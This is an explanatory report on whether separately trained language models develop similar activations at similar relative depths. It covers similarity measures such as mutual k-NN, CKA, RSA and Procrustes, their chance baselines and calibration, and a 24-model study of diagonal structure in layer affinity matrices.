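# Do Different Language Models Develop Similar Activations at Similar Relative Depths?

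## What does it mean for layers of two models to correspond?

Large language models are neural networks that predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. They compute this prediction through a sequence of layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers as an intermediate result. Models differ in how many layers they have, and developers train them separately, often on different data. Layer correspondence is the question of whether the intermediate results in one model nevertheless resemble those in another, for example whether the numbers halfway through a small model resemble those halfway through a much larger model from a competitor. A finding about one layer of one model is more useful if it also helps researchers decide where to look in the next model.

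### Layers, activations and depth

Before the first layer, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers). In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part transforms each token's vector separately. "Layer" here means the complete block with both parts, or the equivalent block in a model of another design.

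Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. Each token therefore has a running vector, which starts as the token's entry in the lookup table and accumulates the output of every layer. Researchers call this the residual stream, an idea that goes back to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). An activation is the state of one token's residual stream at the end of one layer. The number of values in it is the model's width, which is usually the same at every layer.

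Language models vary widely in their number of layers. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (Wolfram and Schein, 2025) compares 24 open-weight models, which are models whose parameters anyone can download. Among them, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers, Google's Gemma 2 9B has 42 and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80. Relative depth is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers in its model, so layer 8 of 16, layer 21 of 42 and layer 40 of 80 all have a relative depth of 0.5. Llama and Gemma are model families, groups of models from one developer that share a design and a training recipe. Because of this shared origin, a resemblance between two Llama models is much less surprising than one between a Llama and a Gemma.

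Researchers often examine a layer with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict some property from the layer's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe is accurate, the property is easy to recover at that layer. Probe accuracy allows only a rough, indirect comparison of models, limited to the properties that researchers chose and had labels for. A direct comparison has to start from the activations themselves.

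### Why the raw numbers do not compare

Activations from two models can't be compared entry by entry if the models have different widths. Suppose we run one sentence through both models and take the activation at the middle layer of each. If one model's vectors have 4,096 entries and the other's have 3,584, the last 512 entries of the longer vector have no counterpart.

Even when two models have the same width, comparing their activations number by number does not help much, because the axes are largely arbitrary. Suppose one model's activation for some text is (3, 4), and its next layer combines the two numbers with the weights (1, 2) to get 1×3 + 2×4 = 11. A second model is identical except that both vectors are rotated by 90 degrees. Its activation is (−4, 3) and its weights are (−2, 1), so its next layer also gets (−2)×(−4) + 1×3 = 11, and the two models behave identically. But their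 activations are at right angles, so they would look unrelated, with a score of zero on cosine similarity, the usual measure of how closely two vectors point the same way.

The same trick works on a whole transformer, as Ashkboos and colleagues (2024) proved in *SliceGPT*, a paper on shrinking models. It works with any orthogonal matrix Q, meaning a rotation, possibly with a reflection, for which QᵀQ is the identity. If we multiply by Q every weight matrix whose output goes into the residual stream, including the lookup table, the stream holds XQ wherever it held X before. The additions still work, since XQ + ZQ = (X + Z)Q. If we also multiply by Qᵀ every matrix that takes its input from the stream, the rotation cancels before it reaches any non-linear step except the normalisation between layers. The common variant, RMSNorm, divides each vector by its overall size, which a rotation doesn't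 change, so RMSNorm(XQ) = RMSNorm(X)Q once the learned scale factors are moved into the next weight matrix. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which singles out one direction, so Ashkboos and colleagues first rewrite models that use it in an equivalent RMSNorm form. The rotated model has different activations in its residual stream but gives the same output for every text.

The theorem shows that rotated twins exist, but not that training would produce them. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) fills that gap for networks trained by plain gradient descent. If the random starting weights favour no direction, as with independent draws from a normal distribution, the possible courses of training have the same probabilities whether or not the activations are rotated, so the rotation a given model ends up with is a matter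 of chance.

In real transformers, however, individual coordinates do have some special significance, according to Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. The provisional explanation is Adam, a widely used training algorithm that rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. Comparing two models entry by entry still doesn't work, because Adam applies the same rule to every coordinate. The order of the coordinates is therefore still accidental, and there is no reason for entry 7 in one model to have the same role as entry 7 in another.

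Rotating a layer's activations doesn't change the angles or distances between texts. In the small example, a second text with the activation (4, 3) would move to (−3, 4), but its angle and distance to the first text would stay the same. Researchers therefore run the same collection of texts through both models and check whether the texts that are close together or far apart in one layer are also close together or far apart in the other. This comparison works for layers of any two widths. Its result can be expressed as a score that takes a layer from each model and returns a single number. The report describes specific scores later.

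### Four possible answers

Computing that number for every pair of layers, one from each model, gives a table called the affinity matrix. If model A has 20 layers and model B has 40, the matrix has 20 rows and 40 columns, and the position of its high values depends on how the layers correspond.

| Possible answer | Best matches in B for layers 5, 10 and 20 of A | Where the high values lie |
|---|---|---|
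| No correspondence | No regular pattern | Scattered, or equally high or low everywhere |
| Same layer number | 5, 10, 20 | A straight line that stops halfway across; layers 21 to 40 of B have no partner |
| Same relative depth | 10, 20, 40 | A straight line from corner to corner |
| Same order of stages, unevenly stretched | For example 5, 24, 40 | A line from corner to corner that bends but never turns back |

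Each pattern would suggest something different about what additional layers do. Matching by layer number would suggest that every model goes through the same opening steps and a deeper model continues for longer. Matching by relative depth would suggest that a deeper model spreads the same work evenly over more, smaller steps. Uneven stretching, an intermediate case, would suggest that some stages take roughly the same number of layers in any model, while others take more layers in deeper models.

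Testing whether layers correspond by number or by relative depth requires two models with different numbers of layers. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B both have 32, so matching their layers by either rule gives the same pairs. A line of high similarity running from the two models' first layers to their last layers is usually called diagonal structure, whether the line is straight or bent. Even for models of unequal depth, then, finding diagonal structure is not enough to show that relative depth is the right scale. One also has to check where the line runs.

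In practice the line is also a band. Each layer only adds to a running sum, so neighbouring layers of one model share much of their content, and a layer that resembles layer 20 of the other model will usually resemble layers 19 and 21 nearly as well. When the band is wide, it can hide a slight bend in the line.

### Two claims that need each other

Wolfram and Schein divide the idea of a shared progression into two claims, neither of which is very informative alone. The first is that within a single model, which texts have activations near each other tends to change with depth. The second is that at corresponding depths in two different models, the same texts tend to have activations near each other.

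Suppose only the agreement between models held. Layer 5 of model A would then agree with layer 10 of model B, but also with layers 2 and 37. This could happen if half the texts were in English and half in German. Every layer of every competent model might separate the two languages, so the scores would be high throughout the matrix, regardless of depth.

Disagreement between the layers of a single model is roughly what we would expect, because layers change the vectors, even when their weights are random. If that were the only pattern, two models might each go through their own arbitrary series of arrangements, with nothing in common, and the similarities in the matrix comparing them would all be low.

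Suppose the layers within a model arrange texts differently, and separately trained models go through the same changes from layer to layer. Then one obvious property of the texts cannot explain the agreement between models, because it would make all the layers similar. The changes also cannot be arbitrary drift, because the models share them. A diagonal of high scores in the matrix for two models is evidence for both claims. If layer 5 of A scores high against layer 10 of B and low against layer 30 of B, then layers 10 and 30 of B must arrange the texts differently, or the two scores would be equal.

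The two claims establish that models share a sequence of properties, but not which properties these are. The properties could be superficial rather than deep. For example, early layers in every model might group texts by their last few characters, and later layers might group them by topic.

### Comparisons before 2025

This kind of work predates large language models, and much of the early evidence comes from small image-recognition networks. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) trained two copies of a small network on a toy problem from different random starting weights. The most active neurons (single coordinates of a layer) behaved quite differently in the two copies. But after the researchers linearly recombined each copy's coordinates to make the two agree as closely as possible, the leading directions were almost identical apart from their sign. They also compared two designs,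 a plain convolutional network and a residual network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The lower layers were noticeably alike, and the resemblance faded towards the top. In two copies of the same convolutional network, the first and last layers agreed but the middle ones did not.

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues gave good reason to think that a similarity measure from 2017 had made the middle layers of separately trained networks look more different than they were. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starts. For each layer of one copy, they found the most similar layer in another copy and counted how often it was at the same position. The positions matched 15.1% of the time with the best version of the 2017 method and 99.3% of the time with their own score, centered kernel alignment (CKA).

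They also compared image networks of different depths, where the possible answers differ. They concluded that as a network gets deeper, the new layers are "effectively inserted in between the old layers", which is evidence against matching by layer number. But relative depth can also mislead, because in some networks a layer at 60% of the depth is in effect already at the end. When they repeated a network's layers eight times, more than half of the resulting layers were very similar to the last one, and linear classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway up.

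In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) studied this question in language models. They ran newspaper text through variants of five early models (ELMo, GPT, GPT-2, BERT and XLNet) with between 3 and 24 layers. All were transformers except most of the ELMo variants, which process words in sequence. Individual neurons hardly matched between models, but whole layers matched fairly well, much as we would expect from the rotation argument. The diagonal was clearest between BERT-base, which has 12 layers, and BERT-large, which has 24, with layers at the same relative depth more alike than layers at different relative depths.

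Across different architectures, the lower layers were more alike than the higher ones. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because lower layers are closer to the input, which is the same words for every model. In a control experiment, the bottom layers of trained models also resembled many layers of untrained models with random weights, so some of the similarity near the bottom probably has little to do with training. Matching early layers are therefore weak evidence for a shared progression.

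The evidence for the diagonal was also narrow, because BERT-base and BERT-large belong to one family and share the same training data and training task (filling in masked words). The pattern broke down between BERT and XLNet, whose lower layers looked more like BERT's higher layers. Wu and colleagues speculated that the cause was XLNet's unusual training task, predicting words in shuffled order. According to Wolfram and Schein, later work mostly compared layers inside one model, copies of one model trained from different random starts, or very small networks, or it used scores that revealed no diagonal. Whether large models from unrelated families line up by depth remained largely untested until 2025.

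## How can activations of different models be compared?

Every measure in common use starts with n texts and one layer from each model, and each layer gives one vector per text. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) uses the activation of the text's last token as this vector, while *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) averages the activations of all its tokens. The vectors form a matrix X for the first model and a matrix Y for the second, each with one row per text and one column per coordinate. The texts are in the same order in both matrices.

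### Mutual k-NN

The measure in Wolfram and Schein's study, mutual k-nearest-neighbour similarity (mutual k-NN), depends only on which texts are close together. For text i, let Aᵢ be the set of the k other texts with the nearest activations in the first model, and let Bᵢ be the corresponding set in the second. The score is the average share of neighbours in common:

mutual k-NN = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

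It ranges from 0 to 1. A small example uses five texts, k = 2, and two models whose activations are each a single number.

| Text | Model 1 | Model 2 | Two nearest in model 1 | Two nearest in model 2 | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup recipe | 0 | 0 | bread, restaurant | bread, restaurant | 1 |
| Bread recipe | 1 | 10 | soup, restaurant | soup, restaurant | 1 |
| Restaurant review | 3 | 30 | bread, soup | hotel, bread | 0.5 |
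| Hotel review | 7 | 45 | restaurant, tax | restaurant, bread | 0.5 |
| Tax form | 12 | 100 | hotel, restaurant | hotel, restaurant | 1 |

The mutual k-NN score is the average of the last column, 0.8. Any change that leaves each text with the same neighbours, such as rotating or uniformly rescaling the activations, leaves the score the same. If model 2 placed the tax form at 1,000 instead of 100, the score would still be 0.8. As a result, two models can get a perfect score despite large differences, for example if they form the same tight clusters of texts but arrange the clusters differently.

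The choice of k seems to have little effect on the pattern across layers. Wolfram and Schein used k = 10, but they found a similar diagonal when they compared Llama 3.1 8B with Gemma 2 9B at other values, even at k = 1, where the score is the share of texts that have the same nearest neighbour in both models.

The number of texts affects the size of the score much more. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) compared vision models with language models on captioned photographs. At k = 10, the median score fell from 0.091 with 256 photographs to 0.0085 with 16,384. A photograph's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection, so the score measures agreement on finer distinctions. The score hardly changed, however, for pairs of language models that differed only in their random seed. Scores from different studies are hard to compare unless k is a similar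 fraction of the number of texts.

### CKA, RSA and the Procrustes map

Linear CKA, a version of the score that Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019, takes account of how strongly texts resemble each other, and not just of which are nearest. First, we subtract the average activation from every row of X and of Y. Then, for every pair of texts in one model, we take the inner product of their activations (multiply matching entries and add up the results). It is large and positive if the two texts differ from the average in the same direction, and negative if they differ in opposite directions. This gives one n-by-n table per model, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, with each table read as one long list of numbers:

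CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Rotating the activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change CKA, but stretching them along a single direction does.

Large entries dominate the sum, so CKA mostly reflects the coarse arrangement of the texts. For the earlier mixture of English and German texts, CKA will be close to 1 if the two languages are far apart in both models' activations, even if the similarities among the English texts are completely different in the two models.

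Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, compares distances. We compute the distance between every two texts in each model, rank the distances from smallest to largest, and correlate the two lists of ranks (Spearman's correlation):

RSA = corr(rank of distances in X, rank of distances in Y)

Applying the same increasing function, such as squaring, to all the distances in one model doesn't change the RSA score. RSA can miss disagreement between close neighbours because they make up so few of the pairs. With 2,048 texts there are about 2.1 million pairs, and at most 1% of them join a text to one of its ten nearest neighbours. Some researchers measure distance as one minus the correlation between two activations. This involves subtracting each vector's own mean entry, which a rotation can change, so rotating a model's activations can change the distances between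 them. Rotation doesn't change Euclidean distance or cosine distance.

The Procrustes map is the rotation or reflection Q that brings the second model's activations as close as possible to the first's:

Q* = the orthogonal Q that minimises ‖X − YQ‖

The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, gives Q* directly. If XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, then Q* = VUᵀ. Gröger and colleagues centre both matrices and turn the remaining mismatch into a score, 1 − ‖X − YQ*‖ / ‖Y‖. The formula requires equal widths, but appending zeros to the narrower vectors achieves this without changing any distance.

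The Procrustes score depends on scale. If X is exactly twice Y, the score is 0, although CKA would be 1. Many comparisons therefore first rescale both matrices to the same overall size. Even then, any difference that a rotation can't undo lowers the score, including harmless ones such as a stretched axis. Procrustes is still useful because it produces a map between models, whereas the other three measures produce only a number.

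Moving the tax form in the small example shows how the measures differ. Here, RSA uses ordinary distance, and both models' activations are rescaled to equal size before the Procrustes comparison.

| Measure | Tax form at 100 | Tax form at 1,000 | What a perfect score requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual k-NN (k = 2) | 0.80 | 0.80 | Same k nearest neighbours for each text |
| RSA | 0.93 | 0.93 | Same order of all distances |
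| Linear CKA | 0.97 | 0.74 | Same distances, up to one common factor |
| Procrustes score | 0.83 | 0.47 | Same distances, once the sizes are equal |

### Stricter and weaker agreement

The last column of the table suggests that the measures form an order, and Shi and colleagues prove that they do. Two models that agree exactly on all distances also agree on them up to a common factor, which makes CKA equal to 1. Agreement up to a common factor implies the same order of distances, so RSA is 1 as well. If the order of all distances is the same, each text must also rank the other texts in the same way, and then mutual k-NN is 1 for every k. (This assumes that RSA uses the same distance as the other measures and that no two distances are tied.)

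The reverse implications do not hold. Squaring all the distances between one model's activations preserves their order, and therefore every neighbour, but generally lowers CKA. So one study can correctly find that two models share their neighbours while another correctly finds that their geometries differ.

The order holds only for exact agreement, which real models never reach. Shi and colleagues point out that a loose requirement on a strict measure can be easier to meet than a tight requirement on a weak one. For example, the English and German texts have a CKA close to 1 but agree little on neighbours. A CKA of 0.9 between two layers therefore does not guarantee any particular mutual k-NN score.

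### What unrelated activations score

Imperfect scores also need a reference point, because two unrelated sets of activations rarely score exactly zero. The score that unrelated sets would get is called the null baseline.

For mutual k-NN, the baseline is k/(n − 1). If the two models are unrelated, the k neighbours of a text in the second model are a random draw from the n − 1 other texts, so each of its neighbours in the first model has a k/(n − 1) chance of being among them. For k = 10 and n = 2,048 the baseline is about 0.005, whatever the width of the models. In the example with five texts it is 2/4 = 0.5, which makes the score of 0.8 much less impressive. As the collection of captioned photographs grew, the score fell by a factor of about ten, but it rose relative to the baseline, from roughly 2 times to 14 times.

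CKA has a baseline that depends on width. Suppose X and Y contain independent noise with the same variance in every direction (isotropic noise), and both have width d. Each entry of XᵀY, divided by n − 1, estimates the covariance between a coordinate of one model and a coordinate of the other. The true covariance is zero, but an estimate from n texts is slightly off, with an average square of 1/(n − 1). CKA squares these errors, so they can't cancel, and there are d² of them. The numerator is therefore about d²/n. By the same reasoning the denominator is about d + d²/n, where the first term comes from the variance of each coordinate. The result is

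CKA of unrelated noise ≈ (d/n) / (1 + d/n)

The baseline score is about 0.67 at a width of 4,096 with 2,048 texts. Someone who didn't know this could easily mistake such a score for strong agreement.

Real activations are less extreme, because most of their variance lies in far fewer directions than the model has coordinates. Shi and colleagues give the average CKA over all random pairings of the texts as √(PR₁ × PR₂)/(n − 1), where n is the number of texts. PR is the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions. It equals the square of the summed variances along a layer's principal directions, divided by the sum of the squared variances. If both layers had a participation ratio of 50, this baseline would be only about 0.02 with 2,048 texts, even at a width of 4,096. Layers of one model can have different participation ratios, so the baseline can also vary within a single affinity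 matrix.

Width can inflate CKA even when two models' activations share some structure. Gröger and colleagues prove that, in a simple case where the true CKA is below 1, the measured CKA approaches 1 as width grows and the number of texts stays fixed, whatever the true value. In their simulations, Procrustes scores also rise with width, while RSA between unrelated activations stays near zero.

One remedy is to use many more texts than effective dimensions. Another is an unbiased version of CKA, which leaves out each text's inner product with itself and adds correction terms. Its baseline is exactly zero, and Shi and colleagues' formula implies that it typically deviates from zero by only 0.0007 when 2,048 texts are paired at random.

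### One score for two whole models

Each of these scores compares two layers. Many researchers want one score for two whole models, but the usual shortcuts, averaging the layer scores and taking their maximum, both cause problems.

Averaging CKA over all layer pairs gives identical models a score below 1, because the layers within a model differ from each other. For example, a three-layer model might have a CKA of 0.8 between neighbouring layers and 0.5 between the first and the last. Comparing it with itself gives a score of 1 for the three pairs that match a layer with itself, 0.8 for four pairs and 0.5 for two, so the average is 7.2/9 = 0.8. A model whose activations change a lot from layer to layer would therefore score lower against itself than a model whose activations barely change would.

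Potter and colleagues report this effect for 23 open-weight models. Microsoft's phi-4 has the highest average of any pair when they compare it with itself, and that average is 0.92. They also compute an alternative, in which each layer counts only with its best match in the other model:

½ × (average over layers i of maxⱼ CKAᵢⱼ + average over layers j of maxᵢ CKAᵢⱼ)

This gives every model a score of exactly 1 against itself. The lowest score among the pairs, between two sizes of Gemma 3, rises from 0.106 to 0.288. However, the formula discards the positions of the best matches, so a high score does not show that layers match in order of depth.

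Searching for the best-matching layers also favours deeper models, a problem Gröger and colleagues call the depth confounder. Suppose the scores of all layer pairs are pure chance, scattered around a baseline with standard deviation σ. The more pairs there are, the further the highest score will lie above the baseline. For M pairs, the expected excess is at most of the order of σ√(log M). A model with 32 layers and one with 42 have 1,344 pairs. If the scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would lie about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the effective number of comparisons is smaller, but deeper models still have an advantage. When Gröger and colleagues generated models out of pure noise, the best CKA was systematically higher for models with 128 layers than for models with 2.

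Picking the best pair inflates the chance score by an amount that depends on σ, which is tiny for mutual k-NN on a reasonably large sample. With k = 10 and 2,048 texts, σ is roughly 0.0005 if we treat the texts as independent. Picking the best of 1,344 pairs would then raise the chance score from about 0.005 to about 0.0065, which matters little if the observed scores are around 0.1 or higher. Neither this effect nor the width effect explains a diagonal by itself, because a diagonal is a pattern in where the high scores lie.

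### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any of these measures. It estimates the baseline from the activations themselves, by breaking the correspondence between the two models' activations and measuring the similarity that remains.

1. Compute the observed score s from X and Y.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that each text's activation in the first model is paired with a random text's activation in the second. Each model's own set of activations stays exactly the same.
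3. Compute the score again and repeat the shuffling, say 200 times. The authors recommend at least this number.
4. Sort the 200 shuffled scores together with the observed one and take the value 95% of the way up, which is number 191 of 201. This is the threshold τ.
5. Compute the calibrated score, which is (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

A perfect score remains 1, and any score that chance could easily produce becomes 0. For instance, a CKA of 0.75 with a threshold of 0.68 becomes 0.22, while a mutual k-NN of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.006 barely changes. The shuffled scores also give a p-value, equal to (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as s) / 201.

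If the reported number is a maximum over layers, steps 2 and 3 have to include the search for that maximum. For each shuffle, the researcher reorders the texts in the same way at every layer of the second model, recomputes the whole matrix, and takes its maximum. The simulations with noise confirmed that calibrating each cell separately and then taking the maximum doesn't remove the inflation.

The method assumes that the texts are interchangeable. If several come from the same document, the shuffling has to account for those groups. The test is also easy to pass, because it only checks for any relationship at all. Two models that only separate English from German would pass, because shuffling mixes the languages.

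### What survived calibration

Gröger and colleagues applied this method to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis holds that as neural networks become more capable, their activations converge, even between models of images and models of text. The test used 1,024 captioned images and 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. For each pair of models, they took the highest score over all pairs of layers, then measured how strongly it correlated with the language model's capability.

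| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes score | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN (k = 10) | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN (k = 100) | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from a smaller set of models. The tendency for similarity to grow with capability remained almost unchanged for mutual k-NN but largely disappeared for the measures of overall geometry. All 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, with p-values below 0.05.

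A further test showed that the models agreed on which items are neighbours but not on how close they are. It used a variant of CKA that gives weight only to pairs of texts at very small distances, and so depends on the exact size of those distances. Raw scores were near 1 but fell to about zero after calibration. The authors conclude that capable models converge on shared neighbourhoods, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

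Shi and colleagues accept the result for mutual k-NN but dispute the one for CKA because of how the maximum score is calibrated. The threshold tends to follow the layer pair with the highest baseline, which may not be the pair that matches best. Suppose a small model has a best CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one has a best CKA of 0.55 and a threshold of 0.40. The larger model has the higher raw score, but after calibration it scores 0.25 and the small model scores 0.375. This could happen merely because one layer of the larger model, perhaps far from the best match, has a high effective dimension.

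They tested this on four families of language models, again paired with vision models. For Meta's original LLaMA models, calibrating the maximum changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. It also removed most or all of the trend in BLOOMZ and OpenLLaMA, but in Pythia the correlation only fell from 0.93 to 0.89. When they instead calibrated a fixed layer, either halfway through the model or at the end, the trend in CKA kept its sign in all four families. For mutual k-NN, whose baseline is the same at every layer, calibration changed the correlation by at most 0.06.

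The results for unbiased CKA are harder to explain. Its baseline is zero at every layer, so calibration should hardly affect it, and in Shi and colleagues' families calibration changed the trend by no more than 0.06. But in Gröger and colleagues' data, the trend disappeared after calibration. This may be because they pooled models from different families, while Shi and colleagues examined each family separately.

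Shi and colleagues' own results are also fragile. They tested only three sizes each of LLaMA and OpenLLaMA, too few for a statistically significant trend. Their main analysis clips unusually large activation values before scaling each vector to length 1. Without the clipping, the trends for BLOOMZ at the middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for mutual k-NN. Mutual k-NN is the safer measure against chance effects, but it is still sensitive to how researchers prepare the activations.

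## Are layers at similar relative depths the most alike?

Wolfram and Schein introduce their result with a web page about training for ice climbing. They ran it through Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B along with 2,047 other texts, most of them news articles. They found the ten texts whose activations were nearest to the climbing page's at layer 10 of Llama, then did the same at layer 20 of Gemma. Seven texts appeared in both sets of ten. Two sets of ten chosen at random would share about 0.05 texts on average (10 × 10 / 2,047).

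Many of the shared neighbours end by inviting the reader to follow someone on Twitter, although their topics seem to have nothing to do with climbing. They include a quiz about a baking show and a report of criminal charges in Sweden. The ending of a text probably matters a lot here because the activations come from its last token.

The climbing page has different neighbours deeper in the two models. Layers 10 and 30 of Llama have none in common. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma share six of ten, and Wolfram and Schein found no such superficial link for these texts. For this one text, then, the neighbours change with depth in similar ways in two models from different companies.

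| Layer of Llama 3.1 8B | Layer of Gemma 2 9B | Relative depths | Shared neighbours | Gemma layer at Llama's relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 32 | 20 of 42 | 31% and 48% | 7 of 10 | 13 |
| 30 of 32 | 40 of 42 | 94% and 95% | 6 of 10 | 39 |

Only the second pair fits equal relative depth well. In the first pair, the Gemma layer is seven layers later than equal relative depth would put it, so "corresponding" here means little more than "in roughly the same part of the model". Both pairs match exactly if layers are counted from the end instead. Layer 10 of Llama and layer 20 of Gemma each have 22 layers after them, and layers 30 and 40 each have two. The example doesn't show which Gemma layer agrees best with Llama's layer 10, so we can't use it to choose between the two rules.

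### The comparison of 24 models

The full study covers 24 open-weight models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. Nine come from Meta, six from Google, and three each from Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. They form 276 pairs, 216 of which are between models from different developers. The other 60 include some easy cases, such as Google's Gemma 2 9B and its instruction-tuned version, which is the same model trained further to follow instructions. One of the 24, Falcon Mamba, is a state-space model, which replaces attention with a fixed-size memory that it updates as it processes text.

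For every pair of models, Wolfram and Schein computed the whole affinity matrix, with one score for each pair of layers. They used the same settings as in the example: 2,048 web texts, the last token's activation, cosine distance and mutual k-NN with k = 10. The high scores in these matrices form a diagonal from the two models' first layers to their last layers. This pattern also appears between models of very different sizes, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B.

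The scores are also far above the chance level of 0.005. Wolfram and Schein calculate that unrelated sets of neighbours would reach 0.4 with a probability of around 10 to the power of −143,449. However, beating chance is a very weak test of similarity, since layers that score 0.4 still disagree on six of every ten neighbours.

Two models can agree well overall but disagree considerably about close neighbours. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) compared the second-to-last layers of 16 models. RSA was about 0.53 over all pairs of texts, but about 0.10 over pairs in which one text was among the nearest 0.5% of texts to the other. In a sample of 2,048 texts, the nearest 0.5% would be ten texts, the same number of neighbours that Wolfram and Schein used. Some of this drop is probably unavoidable, since close pairs differ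 little in distance and small errors can change their order.

### What the statistical test establishes

To test for diagonal structure, Wolfram and Schein had to decide which cells of a rectangular matrix count as its diagonal. Let the deeper model have n layers and the shallower one m. Layer i of the deeper model and layer j of the shallower one lie on what they call the generalized diagonal if

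j ≤ i ≤ j + (n − m)

If the models have equal depth, this is the diagonal, with one cell for each layer. Otherwise it is a band that pairs each layer of the shallower model with n − m + 1 layers of the deeper one, so it becomes very wide when the depths differ a lot.

| Models | Layers | Partners for each layer of the shallower model | Share of the matrix in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B | 32 and 32 | 1 of 32 | 3% |
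| Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B | 32 and 42 | 11 of 42 | 26% |
| Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B | 32 and 80 | 49 of 80 | 61% |
| Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 70B | 16 and 80 | 65 of 80 | 81% |

For every pair of models, the average score was higher inside the band than outside it. Wolfram and Schein first checked this difference with a t-test, the standard test for comparing two averages, and the largest p-value for any pair was 8 × 10⁻⁷. These p-values are too small, because a t-test assumes that the cells are independent measurements. All the cells in one row involve the same layer of one model, and neighbouring rows involve layers that share much of their content, so the matrix contains much less evidence than the same number of independent measurements would.

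Their second test, a block bootstrap, allows for the resemblance between neighbouring cells.

1. Take blocks of 5 by 5 cells from the observed matrix. The blocks may overlap, and a block that runs over one edge continues at the opposite edge.
2. Draw blocks at random, with repeats allowed, and assemble them into a new matrix of the original size. Cells within a block keep their neighbours, but the large-scale arrangement is lost.
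3. Subtract the average outside the band from the average inside it.
4. Do this 100,000 times and count how often the difference is at least as large as in the observed matrix. That share is the p-value.

For most pairs of models, none of the 100,000 scrambled matrices had a difference as large as the real matrix's. The largest p-value for any pair was 0.00484, or 0.0154 with blocks of 10 by 10 cells, which preserve resemblances over a longer range. Wolfram and Schein conclude that every pair of models has diagonal structure. They don't need to correct for the number of tests, because their claim is about all the pairs together and the largest p-value therefore applies to the whole claim.

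The test shows that some correspondence exists, but it can't show that layers match by relative depth. Layers with the same number lie on the lower edge of the band, i = j, and layers at the same distance from the end lie on the upper edge, i = j + (n − m). Both pairs in the ice-climbing example lie exactly on the upper edge. Layers at equal relative depth lie between the two edges. For layer 16 of Mistral 7B, the band includes layers 16 to 64 of Llama 3.1 70B, and the layer at equal relative depth is 40. The two models could pass the test just as well if the best match were always at layer 16 or always at layer 64.

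A very coarse correspondence between layers could also raise the average on the diagonal. Suppose two models have ten layers each, and every layer scores 0.5 with each layer in the same half of the other model and 0.2 with each layer in the opposite half. The ten diagonal cells then average 0.5 and the other ninety average 0.33, although no layer scores higher with its counterpart on the diagonal than with the other layers in that half. Where the band covers 81% of the matrix, the only cells outside it are in the two corners that compare early layers of one model with late layers of the other, so the test shows only that these corners have lower scores on average.

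### Which matching rule fits best

Wolfram and Schein's plot of the best matches is the better evidence for relative depth. For each layer of one model, they found the layer of the other model with the highest score and plotted its relative depth, giving one line per pair of models. If layers match at equal relative depths, the lines should be nearly straight and run from corner to corner.

Wolfram and Schein report that the best matches stay fairly close to proportional depth in every pair of models, so matching layers by number or by distance from the end doesn't work as a general rule. Matching by number would pair the last layer of Mistral 7B with layer 32 of Llama 3.1 70B, which is only 40% of the way through. Matching by distance from the end would pair Mistral's first layer with Llama's layer 49, which is 61% of the way through. Wolfram and Schein also resized all the matrices to the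 same square shape and averaged them, and the high scores in the average matrix again follow the diagonal.

This is strong evidence that relative depth is a good approximation, but the paper doesn't measure how far the matches deviate from it. The paper notes that the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B match almost one to one, and that the middle layers of the larger model are compressed in the smaller one. The best match is also hard to identify when several layers score almost the same. If layers 38 to 44 of one model all score between 0.39 and 0.40 against a layer of the other, a small change in the sample of texts could move the best match by several layers.

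In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) compared ways of matching layers between models. They trained small networks to predict the last-token activations at every layer of one model from those of another. They used seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from three families (Llama, Qwen and Gemma), which gives 42 combinations of a source model and a target model. In one version, the network learned what mixture of source layers to use for each target layer. In two others, they fixed the pairing in advance, either by relative depth or by counting layers from the end.

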